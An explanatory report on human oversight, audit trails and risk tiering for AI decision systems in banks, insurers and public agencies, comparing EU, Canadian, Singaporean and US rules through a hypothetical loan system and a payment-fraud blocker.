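# Human oversight and audit trails for AI decisions in mission-critical systems, by risk tier

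## What oversight and audit trails are, and who inspects them

Human oversight of an AI system means that named people watch the system, judge its outputs and can change or stop them. An audit trail is a set of linked, protected records that lets an outsider reconstruct a decision and the part people played in it. Organisations need both when they let AI make or shape decisions in mission-critical systems, which are systems whose failure would stop their essential work or seriously harm people. Hospitals, banks, insurers, airlines, armed forces and public agencies run such systems.

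"Mission-critical" is an engineering and management term rather than a legal one. EU legislation uses the overlapping category "high-risk", and its definition of a "serious incident" gives a fair idea of the harms at stake. The EU's amended AI Act, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as a malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Organisations sort their systems into risk tiers by the harm each could do, and the tier determines how much oversight and evidence a system needs.

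A hypothetical bank uses AI to assess 4,000 consumer loan applications a day. The system recommends declining 1,000 of them, and a human reviewer accepts or changes each of these recommendations before the applicant hears anything. The other 3,000, which the system recommends approving, go through without an individual human check. If the system stops, so does most of the bank's consumer lending. If it keeps running but makes errors, the bank may turn away people who could have repaid, or lend to people who cannot.

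### What counts as an AI decision

An AI decision can be a recommendation, which has no effect until a person acts on it, or an automatic decision, which takes effect unless someone prevents it. The loan system's 1,000 declines are recommendations, but its 3,000 approvals work as automatic decisions, whatever the bank calls them, because nobody looks at them one by one.

An AI agent pursues a task over several steps, using software tools as it goes. An agent version of the loan system might write to the applicant for missing payslips, query a credit bureau, estimate what the applicant can afford and send the letter. Each step shapes the next, so a reviewer who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell that the agent asked for the wrong payslip at the start. The risk depends more on what the agent is allowed to do than on how sophisticated it is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency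 (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, notes in a framework for its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting (OCC, 2026).

A recommendation can become an automatic decision in practice, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. This tendency is called automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, even though a person takes the last step. One of the EDPS's examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police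 force, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the rating.

Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it operated autonomously and oversee it accordingly. This is practical advice rather than a legal interpretation, and the EDPS does not call every recommendation system an automated decision-maker. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related legal question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under data-protection law when a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank therefore cannot prove that people made its decisions by showing that staff clicked "confirm" each time.

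### Where the human stands

A system's overseer is the person an organisation assigns to oversee it. Under the EDPS definition, oversight requires active involvement, which means monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when that involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm.

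Many arrangements that look like oversight don't give the overseers power to intervene. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school-leavers' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

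The intervention window is the time between an AI output and the last moment when someone can prevent its effect. What a person can still change depends on this window, and overseers can be in three positions relative to it.

Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", no output takes effect until a person accepts it. The bank's declines work this way. The bank decides how much time the reviewer gets by choosing how long to hold back the letter. Review delays each decision, and the queue grows with the volume of cases. The OCC applied the same method to its own framework, which it prepared with the help of AI and which a human then reviewed, edited and approved.

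Under live monitoring, or "human on the loop", the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. At the bank, a risk officer might follow the approval rate through the day and suspend the system if the rate jumps. In other settings, the person may have only seconds to react. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. Overseers can also lack information and training. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The pilots were watching and entitled to intervene, but according to the EDPS, they had too little information and training to override the system with confidence in an emergency.

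In after-the-fact review, people check a sample of cases or the totals once decisions have taken effect. For the bank, this might mean rereading some of last month's approved loans or comparing decline rates between postcodes. Because such a review comes too late to prevent the original harm, the EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind. But someone looking at the totals will notice that declines in one district have doubled, which a reviewer working through single files will probably never notice. The three positions catch different errors, and a system like the bank's can sensibly use all of them.

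### Documentation, logs and the audit trail

An organisation can have plenty of documentation and logs and still lack an audit trail, though people often use the three terms interchangeably.

Documentation sets out what should happen. It includes policies, instructions for use, training material and the oversight file. The oversight file is a standing document that explains who oversees one system, how they do it, and why that is enough for the system's risk tier. The bank's documentation might require the reviewer to read the applicant's income evidence before confirming a decline.

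A log holds the events that a system records automatically as it runs. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of such logging. In the bank's case, the scoring software might record that it produced a decline at 10:42, and the case-management software that a reviewer opened the file at 11:05 and confirmed the decline four seconds later. These entries can be accurate but of little use to an outsider, because the two programs may identify the same application by different numbers, and the income evidence and the letter to the applicant may be stored in two other systems.

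The audit trail links these pieces. It lets someone who was not there start from one applicant's complaint and recover what information the AI had, what it recommended, who reviewed the recommendation, what that person could see, what they decided and what the bank then did. Without those links, no one would see that the reviewer spent four seconds on the file when the policy required them to read the evidence. An audit trail also has to preserve overrides, the human decisions that depart from the AI's output. If the bank stores only the final result, an application that the AI recommended declining but the reviewer approved looks the same as one that the AI also recommended approving.

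### Who inspects

Examiners are officials of a supervisory authority who inspect an organisation. In the United States they work for federal agencies or for the states, and both have started to ask about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that regulators now ask banks about AI during routine examinations. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use. State insurance departments examine US insurers. The work is more concentrated in Canada and Singapore, where the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), respectively, supervise both banks and insurers.

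The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the bank builds the loan system itself, it is both. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act once systems are on the market or in use. For high-risk AI that a bank uses in its financial services, the Act generally gives this job to the authority that already supervises the bank.

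Notified bodies, which are independent organisations designated under EU law, are involved earlier. They test, certify and inspect systems against the Act's requirements, and they mostly assess AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider of a credit-scoring system normally carries out that assessment itself, so in the loan example no notified body would look at the system before it went live.

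Auditors test controls and report on them. Internal auditors are employees of the organisation but should be independent of the team that runs the system; external auditors come from outside firms. Neither has an examiner's legal powers, but they may check more often and in more detail than examiners do, and examiners read their reports.

Courts are the last to inspect the records, and their interest is the narrowest. A judge hearing a rejected applicant's claim wants to know what happened to one application, perhaps years ago, while an examiner mostly wants to know whether the bank's controls work across thousands of applications. The bank therefore needs both statistics on reviewer performance and a detailed record of each case.

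### Which rules apply, and from when

| Rules | Whom they cover | From when | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness | Providers and deployers in the EU, and those elsewhere whose system is sold or whose output is used there | 2 December 2027 | Binding law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | As above, with separate treatment for some products | 2 August 2028 | Binding law |
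| Canada: OSFI Guideline E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions, but not pension plans | 1 May 2027 | Supervisory guideline |
| Singapore: MAS Guidelines on AI Risk Management | All financial institutions, all forms of AI | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028, in two phases | Supervisory guidelines |
| United States: interagency model-risk guidance | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets; excludes generative and agentic AI | 17 April 2026 | Not enforceable |
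| United States: OCC examiner framework | OCC examiners, for use at the banks they supervise | 4 November 2026 | Creates no new duties for banks |

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates from which the Act applies to Annex III uses (originally August 2026) and to regulated products (originally August 2027). In the preamble, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces, the legislators explained the postponement by saying that technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise and assess compliance were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation also now requires providers and deployers only to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, where the Act had previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of it.

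Some mission-critical systems fall largely or wholly outside the Act. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For a group of products that includes aircraft and cars, only a few of its articles apply directly, and most requirements come from sector-specific law. For certain other products, according to the text in Osborne Clarke, the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited.

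Canada's guideline covers models of every kind, from traditional actuarial formulas to machine learning. OSFI's *Backgrounder* describes it as a set of principles that institutions apply in proportion to their size, complexity and risk. The guideline does not prohibit any modelling technique. OSFI allowed 18 months for the transition.

Singapore's guidelines deal with AI specifically. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported their publication on 7 October 2026 and said they also cover risks from third-party AI. According to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026), institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by October 2028. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert summarises the first phase as oversight and risk management systems, and the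 second as controls over the AI life cycle and the capability to run them. These details come from press reports and a tracker, so firms planning their work should confirm them on MAS's site. MAS intends to consult again in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

#### The position in the United States

For fifteen years, US banks used supervisory guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the new guidance to national banks. The new guidance applies to complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies withdrew several older documents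 as well, including the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

In the loan example, the April guidance applies if a large US bank uses a conventional statistical scoring model, but not if a language model reads the application and drafts the recommendation.

Even where the guidance applies, the OCC bulletin tells banks that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the guidance jointly with the OCC and the Federal Reserve, but its *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. That wording allows an examiner to criticise a bank whose poor model controls have contributed to some other failing, such as unsafe lending or a breach of consumer law. The OCC's wording is less explicit but probably allows the same in practice,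 since citing guidance does not exempt a bank from the law.

On 27 August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a final rule, made jointly with the FDIC, on unsafe or unsound practices and on "Matters Requiring Attention", the notices examiners use to tell a bank to correct a problem. The rule's stated aim was to focus supervisors on the most significant risks and violations. A gap in an AI system's paperwork seems less likely to draw such a notice on its own than one connected with actual or probable harm.

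In November, the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) partly filled the gap left for generative and agentic AI by introducing the examiner framework mentioned above. Following an executive order of that autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. The term therefore includes ordinary credit models, not just machines that outperform humans at everything. The framework covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, among other uses. Its sixteen components include human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, documentation and auditability, and internal audit. The framework shows banks what an examiner may raise, but it establishes no supervisory expectations for them, as the law firm Morrison Foerster stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super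 Intelligence* (2026).

The bank must still follow other laws, regardless of what the guidance omits. For instance, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender must be able to give a rejected applicant the specific reasons for the refusal, which it cannot do without some record of how it made the decision.

In April the three agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". This is a formal call for public comment, and it would cover model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Its publication was still unconfirmed in early December 2026.

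## Assigning a system to a risk tier

An organisation has to rate a system before it can decide how to oversee it. It lists the system in an inventory, describes its use, rates its inherent risk and assigns it to a tier. An independent reviewer then confirms the tier, and the organisation records which events will require it to be reassessed.

### Listing the system and describing its use

An organisation can only rate the systems it knows about. In *Guideline E-23*, OSFI expects Canadian institutions to survey their business areas periodically for new models, including models from vendors, and to give each new one a provisional rating. Institutions may exempt models with negligible inherent risk from full governance requirements, but they need a robust process for approving and tracking exemptions, because an examiner could not otherwise tell an exempt model from an overlooked one.

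The description should cover what the system does in this particular business, because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A language model might summarise research notes for analysts, or it might draft the reasons for refusing someone a loan. Canadian institutions asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents, from the requirements for high-risk models. In the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*, the regulator OSFI left that judgement to them, based on how they apply the model. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, asked MAS not to use "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably in its draft guidelines, since the risk comes from the use.

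For example, a description of the loan system would give its daily volumes, list the payslips and credit-bureau data it uses, and note that a reviewer checks only the declines. It would also state that the system does not set interest rates or assess businesses. These limits matter most when someone later wants to use the score for either purpose.

### Inherent risk and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk a system would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with them in place. To find the inherent risk of the loan system's declines, the bank has to assume that 1,000 people a day receive a refusal no one has reviewed. The residual risk depends on how many wrong refusals the reviewer catches, which the bank may not know when it first rates the system.

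OSFI bases governance on a model's inherent risk rating, which determines how often and how thoroughly an institution reviews and monitors the model, how much documentation it needs and how senior its approver must be. OSFI does not expect residual risk to drive the primary oversight, but it considers both measures useful to senior managers, who can see from the difference how much the safeguards are supposed to reduce the risk.

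This order matters because a tier based on residual risk can undermine the safeguards that justified it. Suppose the bank rates the loan system as moderate because reviewers check the declines, and its policy requires less review of moderate systems. The bank could then cut the number of reviewers, and the rating would no longer be accurate.

In a 2026 consultation report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, distinguishes a system's materiality from its risk. Materiality is the system's importance to the institution's viability, critical operations and legal obligations. Risk comes from attributes that could cause harm, such as autonomy and access to sensitive data. An AI agent that performs a minor administrative task has low materiality, but if it has access to important computer systems, it could do great damage by acting outside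 its limits. An organisation that considers only the importance of the task will put that agent in too low a tier.

### Six ways of setting the tier

The EU AI Act assigns risk tiers by intended use. It prohibits some practices, lists high-risk uses in Annex III, and imposes either transparency duties or no specific duties on most other systems. Point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score, but excludes AI that detects financial fraud. A provider can claim an exemption by arguing that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. The exemption is never available for systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate matters such as their economic situation. The loan system does this, so it is high-risk whatever the bank says about its reviewer.

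OSFI has no such list, so each institution builds its own scale with clear and measurable criteria. The quantitative factors include the size and growth of the portfolio a model covers and the potential financial, operational and security impacts. The qualitative factors include the model's purpose, its complexity or autonomy, the reliability of its data, its effect on customers and regulatory risk. The loan system would rate high on any reasonable version of this scale because it handles most of the bank's consumer lending, approves 3,000 applications a day on its own and directly affects applicants.

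MAS's consultation draft of November 2025 proposed three dimensions: impact, complexity and reliance. Most of ASIFMA's members objected to complexity as a primary factor. Like the OCC, they argued that a simple model can be riskier than a complex internal tool, and they added that classing every AI agent as complex makes the factor less useful. The objection is sound for severity of harm, because a ten-line scorecard can wrongly refuse as many people as a neural network. But complexity makes errors harder to find, so it should still count, and ASIFMA would keep it as a secondary factor. Tan reports that respondents to the consultation strongly supported a risk-proportionate approach. Firms should take the wording of the dimensions from the final guidelines rather than the draft.

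The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments, so it would cover a benefits office but not a bank. Departments answer a questionnaire, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers into a percentage score that corresponds to one of four impact levels. The questions concern people's rights, health and economic interests, as well as ecosystems. The duration and reversibility of a decision also affect the level. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels 1 and 2, but a human must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. The directive also covers systems that only support decisions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official sign each case.

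Safeguards can lower the Canadian score, however. The tool's published scoring rules deduct 15% from the raw impact score when a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points. A project with a raw score of 55% would drop below 50%, moving it from level 3 to level 2, where the directive doesn't require a human to make the final decision. OSFI avoids this problem by using inherent risk, though the tool's deduction is capped and changes the level only for scores near a boundary.

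US federal policy has a single risk class, "high-impact" AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to federal agencies in April 2025, applies the term to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects, including effects on civil rights, safety and access to services such as credit and housing. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Having one class makes rating quick, but it groups a system that could wrongly refuse a grant with one that could kill someone, so an agency with many high-impact systems will need its own finer tiers. Agencies should check whether the memorandum has been amended since 2025.

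The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts AI into three levels by how work is divided between human and machine. The AI assists a person at Level 1, works with the person as a team at Level 2, and decides and acts with considerable independence at Level 3. EASA proposed formal specifications along these lines in November 2025. The levels do not measure how bad a failure would be, which engineers establish in a separate safety assessment. A Level 1 system that gives a pilot wrong advice during landing can be more dangerous than a Level 3 system that schedules cabin cleaning.

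The table applies all six methods to the loan system and to a second illustrative system at the same bank, one that blocks suspicious card payments and transfers within a fraction of a second. The last three rows are analogies because the schemes in those rows do not cover private banks.

| Scheme | What sets the tier | Loan system | Payment-fraud blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Intended use, checked against a list | High-risk | Outside the credit-scoring entry |
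| OSFI | The institution's own rating of inherent risk | High | High |
| MAS, as proposed | Impact, complexity and reliance | High impact and reliance | High impact and reliance |
| Canada's directive | Questionnaire score | Probably level 2 or 3 | Probably level 1 or 2 |
| OMB M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis for a significant decision | High-impact | Arguable for a single payment |
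| EASA | Division of work between human and machine | Declines near Level 1, approvals near Level 3 | Near Level 3 |

The schemes rate the fraud blocker differently because its harm depends on how many payments it wrongly blocks. One wrongly blocked payment is a nuisance that a phone call can often fix, so a scheme based on individual decisions will give the system a low rating. But if a faulty update makes it block every payment, the bank's customers cannot buy food or pay their rent until someone turns it off. The EU's drafters wrote point 5(b) to address access to credit, so its exclusion for fraud detection is not a judgment of how important the system is to a bank. If the bank starts using the fraud score to help decide who gets a loan, the score contributes to a creditworthiness assessment, and the bank can probably no longer rely on the exclusion.

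The two systems also differ in how explainable they need to be. The FSB accepts that better predictions may justify a less explainable model for some fraud detection, while AI that an institution relies on heavily for credit decisions may warrant greater explainability. Systems in a high tier therefore don't all need the same controls.

### Why averaging hides a catastrophe

Many organisations score a system on several factors and average the scores. For example, a bank might score five kinds of harm from 1 (minor) to 4 (catastrophic). An average below 1.5 puts a system in the low tier, 1.5 to below 2.5 in the moderate tier, 2.5 to below 3.5 in the high tier, and 3.5 or more in the critical tier.

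| Harm | Fraud blocker | Loan system |
|---|---|---|
| To a customer, from one wrong output | 2 | 3 |
| Financial loss to the bank | 2 | 3 |
| Breach of people's legal rights | 1 | 3 |
| Difficulty of reversing a wrong output | 1 | 2 |
| Disruption of essential work if the system fails | 4 | 3 |
| **Average** | **2.0 (moderate)** | **2.8 (high)** |
| **Worst factor** | **4 (critical)** | **3 (high)** |

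Averaging the factors puts the fraud blocker, which could stop all the bank's payments, in a lower tier than the loan system. Using the worst factor instead puts the fraud blocker in the critical tier and leaves the loan system in the high tier.

Weighting the factors does not solve the problem. The fraud blocker's other four scores average 1.5, so if disruption has weight *w* and the other four share the rest equally, the weighted average is 4*w* + 1.5(1 − *w*). That reaches 3.5 only when *w* is at least 0.8, which would leave little weight for discrimination and financial harm. Adding questions makes the problem worse. With six more factors, each scoring 1, the fraud blocker's total rises from 10 to 16 over eleven factors, but its average falls to about 1.45, which puts it in the low tier even though the system has not changed. A long questionnaire with an additive score, such as Canada's,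 needs a check for this effect.

The worst-factor rule also has a drawback. If people give 4s freely, every system becomes critical, and reviewers spread their attention across all of them. The bank should define a 4 in concrete terms, such as a death or the loss of all payment services for more than an hour. It should also apply the rule only to harms. Autonomy and complexity affect how likely a failure is and how hard it is to catch, but a spam filter is not critical just because it runs unsupervised. The bank can let a high score for autonomy or complexity raise the tier by one step, and use the average to decide which systems within a tier to examine first.

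### Keeping one internal tier

A bank that operates in several countries can assign each system one internal tier, from low to critical, and record each outside classification beside it. The internal tier determines how closely people oversee the system, and the outside classifications determine which additional legal duties apply. This works better than giving the system a different rating for each regulator, because staff would soon lose track of which rating determines the oversight.

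An outside classification may raise the internal tier but never lower it. The bank might decide that any system the EU calls high-risk must be at least in its high tier. The loan system is then "high; EU high-risk", and the fraud blocker is "critical; not listed under EU point 5(b)". A bank subject only to the EU Act would have little reason to watch its fraud blocker closely if it simply adopted the strictest outside label, though doing so would be easier.

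A parent company and its subsidiary can use the same criteria and still assign the same model to different tiers. OSFI warns that a parent's rating may not reflect the risk to a subsidiary or foreign branch, and expects institutions to rate externally developed models on a standalone basis. For example, a scoring model that handles 2% of the parent's lending might handle all of a small subsidiary's.

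### Confirming the tier and reopening it

The team that uses a system usually proposes its tier, and someone outside that team should confirm it. Banks often use "three lines of defence" for this, and the FSB describes how that approach can work for AI. The business unit assesses its own system, a separate risk function may assess it independently, and internal audit may check that the process works. OSFI also wants model reviewers to be independent of the developers, and the reviewers may confirm or challenge the rating before an approver affirms it. In Canadian federal departments, projects at levels 2, 3 and 4 must undergo peer review, with at least one expert consulted at levels 2 and 3, according to a Government of Canada guide (2025).

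If the second person sees only the completed form, they can check the arithmetic but not the answers, so their independence is of little use. At the bank, they should also see the description of use and a few dozen real applications, talk to a reviewer who handles declines, and have the authority to raise the tier. If they and the loan team disagree, the bank should record both ratings and the reason for the final choice.

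A rating also needs an expiry date and a list of events that trigger an earlier review. OSFI's examples are a fall in performance and a material change in a model's use, data or infrastructure. The FSB adds incidents. It also recommends a new materiality assessment when an institution decides to extend a system to critical operations, since institutions often use systems for less important work first. Canada's directive requires departments to update their assessment on a schedule and when a system's functionality or scope changes. A review can also lower the rating, as the FSB notes that the risks from a system's complexity may fall as the technology matures.

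"Material change" is too vague for the people who have to notice one. The bank could instead write down the following illustrative triggers for the loan system:

- The system recommends declining less than 20% or more than 30% of applications over a week. The usual share is 25%.
- The vendor supplies a new version of the model, or the bank adds a source of data.
- Someone proposes using the score for interest rates, business loans or a new group of customers.
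- The bank changes which outputs a human checks.
- A complaint, court ruling or internal test reveals a group of similar errors.

Systems that keep learning from new data have no obvious moment of change, so OSFI tells institutions to set their own criteria for when such a model has materially changed. Institutions also asked OSFI for a grace period to run updated third-party models before validating them. OSFI did not grant one, although an institution may allow exceptions for limited and specific uses. A bank therefore needs to know when its vendor changes a model, and it will usually have to require this notice in the contract.

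### How tiering goes wrong

Counting the human reviewer as a reason for a lower tier is the most tempting mistake, and some rating methods make it easier. K&L Gates' *Managing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier MAS paper on banks' practices, in which a bank's reliance on AI takes into account both the AI's autonomy and human involvement. Automation bias can make a loan system's declines automatic in practice, even if the team could argue that the system has little autonomy because a person accepts each one. The team should therefore rate the declines as if the reviewer confirmed all 1,000, and count the reviewer's work only towards residual risk.

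An assessor can still consider whether human oversight is possible. The FSB lists the feasibility of that oversight as a source of risk, and a system that acts too fast for anyone to stop it, such as the fraud blocker, is inherently more dangerous. The assessor can raise the tier when no safeguard is possible, but should not lower it because one exists.

The Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people, is an example of a risk rating that relied on how people would respond. Its nose-down system was conventional automation rather than AI. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how pilots would respond to several alarms at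 once. During development, Boeing had also increased how far the system could move the aircraft's stabiliser, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change, and that key certification engineers at the regulator were unaware of it.

Less dramatic changes can also make a rating outdated. The bank might extend the loan score to small businesses because it has worked well for consumers, without anyone thinking of this as a new system. An unchanged model can also end up outside its controls. OSFI tells institutions to pay special attention to models that staff use outside the normal production environment, where the usual controls may no longer reduce the risk. An analyst who copies the loan model into a spreadsheet to decide a few hundred urgent cases has created a use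 that needs its own rating.

Another mistake is to split a system into parts that each look harmless. The agent version of the loan system could appear in the inventory as a document reader, an affordability calculator and a letter writer, all labelled "preparatory" or "administrative", even though together they decide whether to refuse someone a loan. Rating the whole chain, from the first input to the effect on the applicant, avoids this mistake, provided every component then gets at least the attention that the chain requires.

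Firms have a practical reason to worry about how finely they must divide systems. ASIFMA told MAS that its draft left unclear whether firms should separately list several agents that run on one underlying system, which could make an inventory unmanageable. It also asked for guidance on how risks grow along a chain of agents. According to the FSB, some banks that reuse agents have found a reasonable compromise. They review each agent, certify it for use within defined boundaries, and track its known risks as well as those of the use cases it serves. A certified document reader can then serve many systems, but the bank still has to rate the loan decision as a whole.

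### Should organisations rate their own systems?

An organisation that rates its own systems can use facts that a legislator cannot know. The bank knows that its fraud blocker could stop all payments and that its loan score does not affect interest rates, but a fixed list of uses captures neither fact. Self-rating also lets an organisation concentrate its effort on higher-risk systems. ASIFMA warns that recording full details of every AI use in a register would be a heavy burden and could discourage firms from adopting new tools, so it proposes recording minimal details for low-risk uses. No authority has the staff to rate every internal tool at every bank, so some self-rating is unavoidable.

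The objection to letting a team rate its own system is that the team usually bears the consequences of the rating. A high tier brings more documents, more senior approval and perhaps months of delay, so a manager with a launch date will find reasons for a lower one, even without intending to deceive. Aviation has also relied on self-assessment, as when the US regulator delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two banks can also rate the same vendor's product differently, which makes it hard for an examiner to compare the banks.

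The EU Act lets providers rate their own systems but makes abuse riskier. A provider that considers a listed system exempt must document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements. These rules are better at deterring deliberate evasion than wishful thinking, because an overoptimistic provider may believe its own mistaken assessment.

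Wishful thinking is easier to detect across many ratings than in a single one. Once a year, internal auditors could re-rate a random sample of the bank's low- and moderate-risk systems without seeing the original scores. Honest disagreements should go in both directions, so if the auditors' ratings are nearly always higher, the business units are underrating their systems, and the bank should re-rate the rest of the low- and moderate-risk systems too.

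## What examiners and auditors ask for, and how they test the answers

The examiner first sends the organisation a list of documents to provide, uses its inventory to choose systems for closer study, and has staff demonstrate their work. The examiner then selects past decisions, traces each one through the records and repeats the human check. Finally, the examiner reports in writing any problems for the organisation to fix. Auditors follow much the same steps.

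US state insurance regulators have drafted an unusually detailed set of questions for this purpose through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates their work. The questions are meant for insurers, but most would suit the loan bank too.

### The request list

The version that NAIC (2026) presented at the end of August has four optional forms of questions, Exhibits A to D. Examiners can cut them down for a narrow inquiry. They would normally send Exhibit A first and could stop there if the insurer's use of AI turns out to be limited or low in inherent risk.

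| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What the loan bank might answer (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of AI systems and models by business area, and an inventory | One lending system, high inherent risk, direct effect on consumers |
| B | Its programme for governing AI, as a narrative or a checklist | The page of the lending policy that tells reviewers to read the income evidence |
| C | Details of each high-risk model | Version, purpose, known limits, date of the last test |
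| D | The data each model uses, and the source | Payslips from the applicant, payment history from a named credit bureau |

In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many of its models directly affect consumers and how many could materially affect its finances. It also supplies its risk-assessment method and an inventory of each model's use, effects and inherent risk. The August version explicitly lists some of these requests that earlier drafts only implied.

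Exhibit B has the questions most relevant to human oversight. For systems that directly affect consumers, the insurer explains whether a human is in the loop, whether volumes are high, how it finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question is useful because a company can keep its review policy unchanged while halving the number of people who carry it out. On the checklist, insurers must give a document name and page number for their answers, so an examiner can check each answer against the source.

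Exhibit C has fifteen questions about each high-risk model. One is whether the model automates a decision, augments it by suggesting an answer to a human, or supports it by giving information without a suggestion. The loan system approves loans automatically but only recommends declines to a human, so the bank would have to answer both "automates" and "augments". Exhibit D lists 24 kinds of data, including criminal convictions, social media and voice analysis, and has a further line for anything unusual.

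### Who decides what is high-risk

Regulators rely on the insurer's own criteria to decide which models belong in Exhibit C, so the temptation to rate a system's risk too low applies here as well.

The August draft gives examiners some ways to check an insurer's ratings. They can ask how the insurer reached them, and the draft tells them to look for inherent risk. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), a version from early in the year, asked how the company dealt with the "residual" risk of unfair trade practices. The newer checklist replaces "residual" with "inherent", so an insurer can no longer answer by pointing to its safeguards. Examiners can also search the inventory for a model that the insurer rated low even though it helps to refuse claims.

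To find systems missing from the bank's inventory, an examiner could compare it with invoices from AI vendors, the list of software that has permission to change customer records, and recent complaints. The examiner could also re-rate a few low-tier systems, as the bank's internal auditors should.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, offered the regulators a rough cross-check at their August meeting. According to the NAIC minutes, Imsirovic would consider the importance of the decision, how much the system can do alone, whether the company can explain its results, how quickly it can change, and how much the company depends on a vendor. An examiner whose rating on these factors is much higher than the company's has a reason to ask for Exhibit C.

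### The 2026 pilot and the industry's objections

Twelve states tried the questions on insurers in 2026. Ten were in the original plan, and California and Louisiana joined later. The pilot began in March and was due to run through September, according to NAIC minutes. Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change the questions, so the pilot was better for testing the wording than for comparing insurers.

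Hilton's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reported that insurers' trade groups criticised the project heavily before it started. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose 275 members hold 93% of the industry's US assets, asked for voluntary participation, no punitive measures during the pilot, and no later use of the findings that would unfairly prejudice participants. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* gave insurers the legal advice to treat a request as a "de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could influence what examiners look at later. That was prudent, because the draft instructions tell regulators that the answers should affect the examinations they plan.

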